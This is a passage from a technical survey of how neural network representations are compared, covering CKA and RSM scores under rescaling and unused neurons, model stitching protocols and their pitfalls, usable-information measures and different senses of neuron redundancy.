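Theiss and colleagues calculate how much a score can change while the function stays the same, for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU or a similar activation function. They group neurons by where they switch on, as in their test for whether two networks are related. They call a group essential if its neurons together make the output bend there, which means $\beta_q \neq 0$. At least one neuron from each essential group must remain. All other features are auxiliary, including those of neurons that cancel one another or have outgoing weights of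 zero.

The RSM splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{RSM} = \underbrace{\sum_{\ell} \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k} \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The columns $f_\ell$ and $u_k$ hold the activations of the distinct features, and each $\gamma$ is a positive weight that grows with a feature's scale and number of copies. With ReLU, rescaling can give every $\gamma$ any positive value without changing the output. If the activation function doesn't allow rescaling, adding copies of a feature can still raise its weight in whole-number steps.

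Auxiliary features can make a network resemble one that computes a different function. A network with hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ that outputs their sum computes XOR, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. CKA between its hidden layer and that of the original two-bit network is 0.63. Adding the two XOR neurons to the two-bit network, with incoming weights 10 times as large and outgoing weights of zero, raises the CKA to 0.99995, although the two-bit network still outputs $(a, b)$.

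### How far the score can move

Theiss and colleagues prove their general results for a different score that is common in neuroscience, the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two RSMs. This score ranges from −1 to 1, and it is −0.18 for the two rescaled networks at the start.

They fix a function and a reference RSM, which could come from another network or brain recordings, and ask which scores are possible at each width. Adding one neuron always widens the range, until it reaches a limit. To see why, suppose some wider network has a higher score than any network of the current width. The wider network's RSM is a sum over its neurons, so at least one of those neurons would improve the score if we added it on its own. We can add it without changing the function by setting its outgoing weights to zero.

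The network has to keep its essential features, but we can make them as small as we like and enlarge their outgoing weights to compensate. The auxiliary features then determine almost the whole RSM, and they can be anything that a ReLU neuron can compute. So the highest and lowest possible scores are the same whatever function the network computes, and depend only on the activation function, the test inputs and the reference.

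How extreme those scores can be depends on whether the test inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, even if negative weights are allowed. This is usually true when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input. For 32 × 32-pixel colour images, the limit is 3,073 images. If the inputs are affinely independent, then for any function and any reference, some networks that compute the function score arbitrarily close to 1 and others arbitrarily close to −1.

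The construction behind this result is simple. With affinely independent inputs, some ReLU neuron is active on any two chosen inputs and on no others. Its only off-diagonal contribution to the RSM is the entry for that pair, and its scale sets the size of the entry. With one such neuron per pair, we can therefore write any pattern into the RSM, entry by entry. The pair with the lowest target value doesn't need a neuron, because a correlation ignores constants added to all entries. With $P$ inputs, the number of neurons needed beyond the minimum for the function is therefore at most

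$$\frac{P(P-1)}{2} - 1$$

For 100 inputs this is 4,949, which is more spare neurons than most layers have. But that number is for matching an arbitrary reference. If the reference is the RSM of another ReLU network with 512 neurons, 512 additional neurons are enough to bring the score as close to 1 as one likes, as in the XOR example.

If the inputs are not affinely independent, the limits can be tighter. Theiss and colleagues test one-input networks on −1, 0 and 1, with a reference in which −1 and 1 are similar to each other and neither is similar to 0. A ReLU neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activation is the average of the other two, so no ReLU network of any width has a positive correlation with this reference. A low score here is due to the choice of inputs and would occur whatever function the network computed.

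These results also weaken a popular explanation for why different networks often have similar representations, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that learn them must converge. Theiss and colleagues point out that people usually train larger networks on harder tasks, and the extra width can allow as many different representations as before. When trained networks resemble each other, as the ten copies in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test did, task difficulty is not enough to explain the resemblance. The training procedure or the architecture must also favour some of the possible representations.

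### Small networks that learned XOR

The networks above were built by hand, but some of this variety also appears in trained networks. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, using −1 and 1 as inputs instead of 0 and 1. The 296 networks that reached almost zero error fell into six types. Three types depend only on the difference between the two inputs, and the other three depend only on their sum.

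The most common type, with 88 networks, computes the absolute value of the sum of the two inputs, which is large when they agree. The second most common, with 83, computes the absolute value of their difference, which is large when they disagree. Each neuron in the first type is active on just one input pair, either (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and each neuron in the second on either (−1, 1) or (1, −1). CKA between idealised versions of the two types is 0.2, even though both classify all four pairs correctly.

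This is weaker than computing the same function, because the two types disagree on other inputs. On (0, 0), for example, their outputs have opposite signs. To hold the function fixed, Theiss and colleagues took a network from one family and added a neuron from the other family with outgoing weights of zero, then copied and enlarged that neuron. The network's RSM became nearly uncorrelated with its earlier RSM and very similar to that of the other family, although its output did not change on any input.

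Training produced different representations here, but not the large unused neuron. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, a neuron with outgoing weights of zero no longer receives a gradient, and any weight decay shrinks its incoming weights.

### Choosing the smallest weights

If training favours small weights, it may also favour one representation. To examine this, Theiss and colleagues take all networks of a given width that their list of changes can turn into one another, and choose those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases.

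In the original two-bit network, the neuron for $a$ has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so their squares add up to 2. Scaling by 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, and the sum of squares rises to $10^2 + 0.1^2 = 100.01$. The function fixes the product of the two weights, and the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal. With 100 copies, the sum is smallest when every copy has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The squares then add up to 2 again, and the copies together contribute as much to the RSM as the original neuron. Auxiliary neurons with no effect on the output would only add to the sum, so minimizing it removes them.

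In the resulting RSM, each essential group has a total weight of $\lVert\beta_q\rVert$, the strength of its effect on the output. If the network had to output $(3a, b)$, the feature for $a$ would count three times as much as the one for $b$. Representations would then differ only where the computation differs, which is what people usually hope for when they compare RSMs.

The result has two conditions. First, the essential neurons must be able to reproduce the linear part of the function at the given width without auxiliary neurons. Second, there must be only one way to do so, which is not guaranteed because a ReLU neuron can face either way at its bend. Theiss and colleagues show that there is only one way if the matrices $\beta_q \bar{w}_q^\top$ are linearly independent, where $\bar{w}_q$ contains the incoming weights and bias of group $q$, scaled to length 1. All six types of XOR network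 meet both conditions.

The tent function fails the second condition. The incoming weights and biases of its two three-neuron networks differ only in sign, so the same rescaling minimizes the sum of squares for both, and the minimum is equal. With one input and one output, the guarantee covers at most two bends, and the tent has three. The limit is the number of outputs times one more than the number of inputs, so it can be much higher in larger networks.

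Theiss and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the squared activations and the squared outgoing weights. This sum depends on the test inputs and sometimes has no minimum. For example, if the only neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ and the test inputs are −1, 0 and 1, it is never active. One can then keep enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight towards zero, while its activations on the test inputs stay at zero.

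Both selection rules come from earlier work by Braun, Grant and Saxe, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), on two-layer linear networks. They showed that such networks can compute the same function with different RSMs, or different functions with the same RSM, and that minimising the norm restores the correspondence between function and RSM. In a linear network, every hidden feature is a weighted sum of the inputs. A ReLU network can also add features that bend at any point, so its representations have more freedom, and minimising the norm removes this extra freedom only under the additional conditions.

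All of this shows what is possible in one hidden layer. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, but Theiss and colleagues don't show whether ordinary training reaches the minimum, or how close it gets.

### Four neurons on a ring

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study a much more restricted change. Their network's task is to reproduce input points that lie on a circle. It has four ReLU neurons without biases, whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron is active for points within 90 degrees of its weight vector. The only free parameter is the angle $\varphi$, which rotates all four vectors together.

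For any $\varphi$, a linear readout recovers the point $x$ exactly. Each neuron's arrow is also its vector of outgoing weights, so two neurons with opposite arrows $w$ and $-w$ form a linear group. Together they contribute $w\,(w \cdot x)$, the part of $x$ along $w$. The other pair contributes the part perpendicular to $w$, and the two parts add up to $x$.

Suppose the layer's inputs are the points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. With $\varphi = 0$, each point activates one neuron, and the inner product between the responses to any two different points is 0. With $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, each point activates two neurons, with strengths $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. Neighbouring points share one of these neurons, so the inner product between their responses is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. For opposite points, it is still 0.

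| Turn $\varphi$ | Inner product of neighbouring points | CKA with the unturned layer | Error in reproducing the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 |

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this equivalence. If a rotation leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and the task and its error measure share this symmetry, then turning the representation and its readout together never affects performance. The RSM stays the same only if the turn amounts to a rotation of the layer's activations, and for the ring it doesn't.

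Their claim doesn't extend to tasks that treat some directions differently from others. One such task is to tell the horizontal pair of test points, at 0 and 180 degrees, from the vertical pair, at 90 and 270 degrees. At $\varphi = 0$, adding the activations of neurons 1 and 3 and subtracting those of neurons 2 and 4 gives 1 for the horizontal points and −1 for the vertical ones. As $\varphi$ increases, these values shrink to $\pm(\cos\varphi - \sin\varphi)$, and at 45 degrees they are both 0.

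No other linear readout works at 45 degrees either. If we write $h$ for the layer's response to a point and $c$ for $1/\sqrt{2}$, then

$$h(0°) + h(180°) = (c, c, c, c) = h(90°) + h(270°)$$

The two horizontal points therefore always have the same total score as the two vertical ones, so a readout can't put both horizontal points above a threshold and both vertical points below it. The CKA of 0.82 reflects this difference, because on these four inputs the turned layer loses only the direction that separates the two pairs. The turned layer still determines the point exactly, but a later layer would need a nonlinear step to separate the pairs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that sensitivity to the angle may be a bug or a feature, depending on the question.

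The ring is also an awkward case for Theiss and colleagues' terms. All four neurons are auxiliary because the output never bends, yet the network needs them to reproduce its input. So a feature that the network uses can still be auxiliary, because the function doesn't require a bend at that place. Minimising the weights doesn't determine the angle either, because the sum of the squared weights is 8 for every $\varphi$.

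Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same freedom when they trained small ReLU networks to reproduce two-dimensional random inputs, using SGD with weight decay. Networks with four neurons learned evenly spaced arrows, but the angle of the arrangement varied between runs. As training continued, the angle kept drifting, and the RSM drifted with it.

With more neurons, evenly spaced around the circle, the angle matters less. For $n$ neurons, where $n$ is a multiple of 4, the normalised inner product of neighbouring test points varies by

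$$\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

That is 0.5 for 4 neurons but only 0.025 for 16. Theiss and colleagues' range grows with width because it includes all scalings and all unused features, whereas here the neurons stay the same size and evenly spaced. But the neurons in a wide layer aren't always evenly spaced after training. When the noise in SGD was large, 15 neurons collapsed onto four directions, forming groups of copies. Penalising activity silenced all but four neurons. In both cases the RSM varied almost as much as in a layer of four neurons.

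They then trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with the same number of active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the difference in angle grew (a correlation of −0.91). The reconstruction error was unrelated to the angle (a correlation of 0.03). Cui and colleagues' correction for similarities between inputs doesn't remove the effect in general. So training can produce representations that work equally well but score as different, at least when the data have an exact symmetry. Most image tasks lack such a symmetry, because upside-down photographs are usually less common than upright ones.

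### Nine measures and one rescaling

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, measured the size of the effect in realistically sized networks, using three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. He multiplied each neuron's activation by its own random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights to compensate exactly. He then compared the last hidden layer before and after the change on 25,000 images, and repeated this with 50 sets of factors per network.

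Armenta ran nine measures. One of them, Gromov–Wasserstein distance, failed to give a usable result. Another compares the networks' outputs and was close to 0, which confirms that the function hadn't changed. A third, angular CKA, is just CKA expressed as an angle. That leaves six distinct measures of the hidden layer, and none of them treated the two versions as identical. Four of them would give exactly 1 for identical layers:

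| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Bures similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| RSA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The other two are distances, which would be 0 for identical layers. Procrustes distance was between 632 and 1,471, and soft-matching distance, which pairs up neurons, was between 22 and 61. Neither was normalised, so their sizes are hard to interpret.

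These scores are far above the two-bit network's 0.02, probably because random factors enlarge some neurons and shrink others regardless of what they encode, so much of the change averages out over the layer's 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. The two-bit network has only two neurons and scales them in opposite ways. A wider range of factors would probably lower the scores. Even so, two trained networks with a CKA of 0.90 may still compute the same function.

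CCA and PWCCA, two measures outside Armenta's comparison, would give the same scores with or without this rescaling. SVCCA scores would change, because SVCCA discards weak directions and rescaling changes which directions are weak enough to discard. But CCA also gave the two-bit network a perfect score after a neuron that the readout needed was deleted.

Armenta's own proposal is to compare something other than hidden activations. Near almost every input $x$, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, $Jx + c$. His knowledge matrix has one row per output and one column per input number. Each entry is the corresponding entry of $J$ times that input number, and a final column holds $c$, so each row adds up to the output. For the two-bit network at the input (1, 1), the matrix is

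$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The knowledge matrix stays the same if we rescale the neurons, copy them or add unused ones, because it depends only on the function near the input $x$. It can still differ greatly between two networks whose outputs are almost equal everywhere, since a small difference between the outputs can have a steep slope. In one test on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, hidden activations worked better than knowledge matrices with five of six detectors. Because the matrix has no entries for hidden neurons, we can't use it to tell whether one neuron duplicates another.

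## Replacing one representation with another

Similarity indices compare two sets of activations, but they do not measure whether later layers can use one set in place of the other. Stitching tests this directly. It replaces the first part of a trained network, the receiver, with the first part of another network, the sender, followed by a simple trainable map, the stitch. Researchers then train only the stitch and measure how well the combined network performs.

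Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the loss of the best stitched network minus the receiver's own loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $r$ is the sender's representation, $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of the receiver after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted stitches, and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the test error. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing the receiver's first $\ell$ layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. The drop could be smaller, because training may not have found the best stitch.

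Stitching gives the right answer in both cases where CKA failed on the two-bit network. CKA was only 0.02 between the two rescaled copies that output the same bits, but a stitch that divides the first activation by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 makes the second copy's readout work with the first copy's hidden layer. The inverse stitch works in the other direction, so the penalty is zero both ways. CKA was still 0.99995 after we deleted the neuron for $b$ from the network with $a$ scaled by 10, but no stitch can recover $b$ from $a$, so the stitched network gets the second output right only half the time.

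### What the stitch may change

The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ decides which differences between two representations count.

| Permitted stitch | Differences it can undo |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Permutation | The order of the neurons |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | Also the scale of each neuron |
| Rotation with overall scaling | The same differences that CKA ignores |
| Affine map (linear map plus a constant) | Any invertible linear map, and extra features that the receiver doesn't need |
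| 1 × 1 convolution | The same for channels, but with one mixture for all positions in the image |

Most studies of convolutional networks use the last kind. Bansal and colleagues point out that shuffling the positions in a layer's feature maps leaves CKA unchanged, because it only reorders the columns of the activation matrix. But the shuffle would ruin the input to the next filters, and a 1 × 1 convolution can't undo it.

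Stitching is also looser than Chen and colleagues' definition of functional equivalence, because the stitch doesn't have to be invertible and only the final output has to match. The two tent networks have the same outgoing weights, so each one's readout works with the other's activations even without a stitch. But the original network's activations are all zero at both $x = -2$ and $x = -3$, while the reversed network's are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), so no function can compute the reversed network's activations from the original's.

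A powerful enough stitch could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. It was low only at the earliest layers, which CKA also rated as similar to random ones. When they retrained all the later layers instead of training only a stitch, the results no longer distinguished a trained sender from a random one.

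### Early results and disagreements with CKA

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether networks with different parameters capture the same visual information. According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained on pictures of places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

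*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) compared two ways of finding the stitch. Direct matching picks the linear map that brings the sender's activations closest to the receiver's, without using the final output. Task loss matching trains the stitch to make the final output correct. Between two ResNet-20 networks with different seeds, task loss matching gave nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed completely at several layers.

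They also forced most entries of the stitch to zero, to see whether a few sender neurons could replace each receiver neuron. Direct matching broke down when 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, while task loss matching was less affected. They conclude that neurons in two layers typically don't correspond one to one. This agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' results for permutations with rescaling.

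In their experiment most relevant to redundancy, they stitched a network to itself. The stitch started as the identity, and they trained it to keep the network's performance while lowering the CKA between the original and the stitched activations. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 when they stitched pairs of different ResNets.

Bansal and colleagues found similar disagreements between CKA and stitching without trying to produce them. CKA between a self-supervised network (one that learned its features without labels) and a supervised one, both trained on CIFAR-10, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. CKA between a network trained on 5,000 images and another trained on 25,000 fell as low as 0, yet the early layers of the network trained on more images improved a receiver trained on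 fewer.

CKA and stitching measure different things. Adding 1,000 random features to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can give them all a weight of zero. The stitching penalty depends only on what the receiver can use for the task.

### Stitching between layers of one network

Stitching the activations at layer 3 of a network into the same network after layer 6 skips layers 4 to 6. If the stitched network works as well as the original, one linear map can replace those three layers, which are then redundant for this task. Stitching from layer 6 back into the network after layer 3 runs layers 4 to 6 twice. If that works, it shows that those layers can still process layer 6's activations, but not that any layer is dispensable.

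Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues came closest to this experiment in *Model Stitching* (2023). They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, each to over 90% accuracy. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, including pairs with the same architecture, they stitched every residual block of one into every block of the other. A layer fit nearly every receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, however far apart the two were, although they had expected it to fit just one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitches from early to late layers generally failed.

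So these networks show little sign of redundant layers, at least of the kind that a single convolution could replace. But the comparison is not quite fair, because later layers have smaller grids. A stitch from an early layer to a late one also has to shrink the image, which loses detail, while a stitch in the other direction only has to enlarge it.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late activations may work so well in an early layer because late layers keep more detail than people think, or because the receiver needs only the class, which late layers certainly contain. They also suspect that the stitch may "hack" the receiver by feeding it activations that look nothing like its usual ones but lead to the right answer. To test this, they measured how far the stitched activations were from those the receiver would normally compute, both for the ordinary stitch and for one trained to minimise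 that distance. The distance was usually larger for the ordinary stitch, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, and they drew no firm conclusion.

### Colours in place of digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that stitching can succeed even when two representations carry entirely different information. They trained networks on different versions of a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network classified digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape was useful. Another classified plain patches of colour with no digit.

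They then trained and tested the stitches on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The colour network could be successfully stitched to the digit network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

Some information about shape could leak through a sender even if the sender doesn't need it, so they also stitched the colour network into a classifier of grey digits, using only plain patches of colour to train and test the stitch. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy on these patches at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own digits.

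They also replaced the sender with noise. For each of ten classes, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 examples by adding more noise to it. Stitching this noise into the digit network worked fully. The table shows top-1 accuracy, in percent, for larger networks. Stylised images are photographs with altered textures, so that a network has to rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies recordings as spectrograms.

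| Sender and receiver | Stitch before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylised | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

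The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the stylised network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The stylised network never reached the baseline as a sender, and the birdsong receiver reached it only when the stitch was just before its classifier.

### Why a simple map is enough

A little linear algebra explains most of this. Let $m_k$ be the sender's average response to class $k$, and let $t_k$ be any response that the receiver would assign to class $k$. A linear stitch $S$ then has to satisfy

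$$S\,m_k = t_k \quad\text{for } k = 1,\dots,10$$

Such a map exists for any choice of the $t_k$ if the ten vectors $m_k$ are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a layer of several hundred neurons practically always are. As long as the sender's responses stay close to their class averages, the receiver will classify them correctly, whatever made them cluster. A convolutional stitch has less freedom, because it must use the same mixture at every position. Smith and colleagues also believe that clustering is the main reason, and they found that accuracy dropped when they increased the noise around each cluster.

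The equation doesn't require the stitch to match corresponding classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 should be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, so the stitch succeeded here by matching features that are not the same.

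Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't rule this out. A random sender fails because it separates the classes poorly, at least in later layers, whereas a trained colour classifier separates them perfectly.

Success therefore shows that the sender has some signal from which the receiver can produce the right answers on the test data. How misleading that success can be depends on the data. Suppose the sender keeps only bit $a$ and the receiver outputs bit $b$. If the test set contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the stitch can pass $a$ through unchanged and the penalty is zero. Tested on all four possible inputs, the stitched network is right half the time. A test set with digits on random backgrounds should reveal the colour network's reliance on colour in the same way. The experiments with noise, birdsong and plain colours go further and give the stitch a new task. They show what a stitch can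 do, but not how often it misleads people who compare two networks on the task both were trained for.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a negative penalty identifies a better representation. Smith and colleagues found that the colour network improved the digit network and that, at some layers, the digit network also improved the colour network, but they can't each be better than the other. Stitching a digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the stitch must do more than align two representations.

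Failure is no easier to interpret. Either no suitable map exists or training didn't find it, and the accuracy alone doesn't reveal which.

### Stricter protocols

One remedy is to constrain the stitch by returning to direct matching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), by Balogh and Jelasity, recommends this as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing outputs. A stitch that has to reproduce the receiver's usual activations can't easily hack the receiver. But direct matching treats every deviation alike, whether or not the receiver is sensitive to it. In the two-bit network with $a$ scaled by 10, a direct match restricted to one dimension would keep $a$ and discard $b$, just as CKA does. Csiszárik and colleagues saw the same problem in a trained network, where task loss matching clearly outperformed direct matching when stitches were limited to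 4, 8 or 16 dimensions.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) change the training data instead. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's response almost exactly matches its response to the image. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs, using the receiver's response to each input as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

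In the example with bits, the sender can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 0), so both serve as substitutes for (1, 1). The receiver outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). The best a stitch can do is output one half for both, and it does equally badly on the real test set. If both networks had relied on $a$, the targets would have been consistent. The targets must come from the receiver, because the correct label would be the same for an image and its artificial substitute.

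Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from a single coloured pixel that indicated the class. It does barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With standard stitching, its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a normal network, whichever training target they used. With the artificial inputs, the agreement quickly dropped to chance. It dropped much less for a network with a different seed.

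They also re-examined an earlier finding that networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier) are functionally similar to ordinary networks. With the new protocol, they found differences that standard stitching had missed. Two attack-resistant networks were more similar to each other than any other pair.

The artificial inputs are also the method's weakness, because two networks may treat every real photograph alike but disagree about inputs that can look like noise to a person. In that case, a low score reflects how the networks behave far from their data, which may or may not matter. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against. They tested only image classifiers.

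### Usable information

In January 2026 a proposal appeared that treats stitching and similarity indices as measurements of the same kind. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from the idea that information only counts if a given kind of predictor can use it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information in a representation $Z$ about a task $Y$ is the amount by which $Z$ lowers the best achievable loss:

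$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves on the task given $Z$, and $L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing)$ is the lowest without any input. For example, the two bits $(a, b)$ determine their XOR, so they contain one bit of information about it. But the usable information for a linear classifier is zero, because its best strategy is to give both answers a probability of one half.

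The usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1, Z_2)$$

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds anything to the other. To connect this with stitching, they let $\mathcal{V}$ consist of the receiver's later layers, applied either directly to $Z_2$ or to $Z_1$ after any permitted stitch. They then prove that

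$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1) = \max\big(0,\ \text{best stitched loss} - \text{receiver's own loss}\big)$$

The added usable information is the stitching penalty, measured in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero. The proof is short because $\mathcal{V}$ is chosen so that a predictor with access to both representations can use whichever works better but cannot combine them.

An example shows why that restriction matters. Suppose the correct answer is one bit, and two representations each hold one bit that matches it on 80% of inputs, with independent errors. Either can replace the other without lowering accuracy, so the added usable information is zero in both directions. But each carries information that the other lacks, because the two agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those.

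The example also contradicts a more general result in the paper. Almudévar and Ortega state that, with unrestricted stitches and an optimal receiver, perfect stitching is possible exactly when the sender contains all of the receiver's information about the task. But they define perfect stitching as equal average loss, which can result from errors on different inputs. The statement holds if the receiver's representation determines the answer without error.

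For representational similarity, the task becomes to predict one layer from the other:

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal{V}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(Z_2, \psi(Z_1)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}$$

This is the share of the variance in $Z_2$ that a map from $Z_1$ can explain, and the final score is the lower of the values for the two directions. If two layers can each reproduce the other exactly, they are also functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input, provided that chaining two permitted maps gives another permitted map. The converse is false, as the tent networks show.

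Almudévar and Ortega hypothesize that CKA measures usable information. They test this on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers but do not prove it. In the fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely followed their score for rotations with overall scaling ($R^2 = 0.94$ and $0.91$), while SVCCA followed it less closely ($0.65$). Pairs with a representational score near 1 nearly always kept at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy after stitching, but so did many pairs with low scores.

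When the two scores agree closely, they also miss the same differences. If we delete the neuron for $b$ from the network with $a$ scaled by 10, the remaining neuron still explains 99% of the variance, so the representational score is 0.99 even though one of the two outputs is lost. The guarantee applies only to a score of exactly 1. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity that CKA computes after centring, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. The deleted neuron example shows that a useful bound cannot depend on alignment alone and must also account for how strongly the receiver relies on weak directions.

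### When A can replace B but B can't replace A

CKA gives the same score in both directions, but stitching often doesn't. A layer with both bits can replace a layer with only $a$, but not vice versa. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but those of a narrow network didn't improve a wide one. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, the results often differed considerably between the two directions.

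Whether an early layer can replace a later one, or the reverse, can depend on the kind of stitch allowed. Almudévar and Ortega argue that an early layer can always replace a later one in the same network, because the layers in between can serve as the stitch, while the reverse may fail because those layers have discarded information. Hernandez and colleagues observed the opposite, with late layers replacing early ones. Their stitches were single convolutions, which can't compute what several layers compute but can pass on a class that is already easy to extract.

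Almudévar and Ortega therefore require success in both directions before they call two representations similar. To test for redundancy after removing some neurons from a layer, we only need to check whether the reduced layer can replace the full one. The full layer can always replace the reduced one, since the stitch only has to ignore the extra neurons.

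## Redundancy without duplicates

A layer can contain spare neurons even if no two neurons are alike. Suppose we add a third neuron, which computes $a + b$, to the two-bit network. Over the four possible inputs, CKA is 0 between the neurons for $a$ and $b$, and 0.5 between either of them and the new neuron, so a search for matching pairs finds nothing. But each of the three is a weighted sum of the other two. For example, $b$ is $(a+b) - a$. If the outgoing weights are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, we can delete the third neuron and add $u_3$ to both $u_1$ and $u_2$ without changing the total the next layer receives.

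Now suppose the third neuron computes $a$ XOR $b$ instead. (A single ReLU neuron can't compute XOR directly from the bits, so this must be the second hidden layer or later.) If all four inputs are equally common, every pair of these neurons is statistically independent and has a CKA of 0. Any two of them determine the third, because $b$ equals $a$ XOR ($a$ XOR $b$), but a weighted sum of the two explains none of the third neuron's variance.

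### Four meanings of "redundant"

| Meaning | Test | Is $a + b$ redundant, given $a$ and $b$? | Is $a$ XOR $b$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Another neuron has the same activations, up to scale | No | No |
| Linearly predictable | A weighted sum of other neurons, plus a constant, gives its activation | Yes | No |
| Informationally recoverable | The other neurons determine its activation | Yes | Yes |
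| Unused by the output | Deleting it leaves the output unchanged | Depends on the outgoing weights | Depends on the outgoing weights |

A copied neuron is always linearly predictable, and a linearly predictable neuron is always recoverable. Neither property determines whether the output uses the neuron. If a linearly predictable neuron is removed, the next layer can compensate by changing its weights, but compensating for the XOR neuron would require an extra nonlinear step.

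Redundancy in these senses is also a property of a set of neurons. Each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ is redundant as long as the other two are present, but only one of them can be removed.

Chen and colleagues shrank VGG16 to 23% of its parameters on CIFAR-10 by merging matching neurons. This method detects only copies, so redundancy in its other senses has to be measured differently.

### Prunable neurons and predictable neurons

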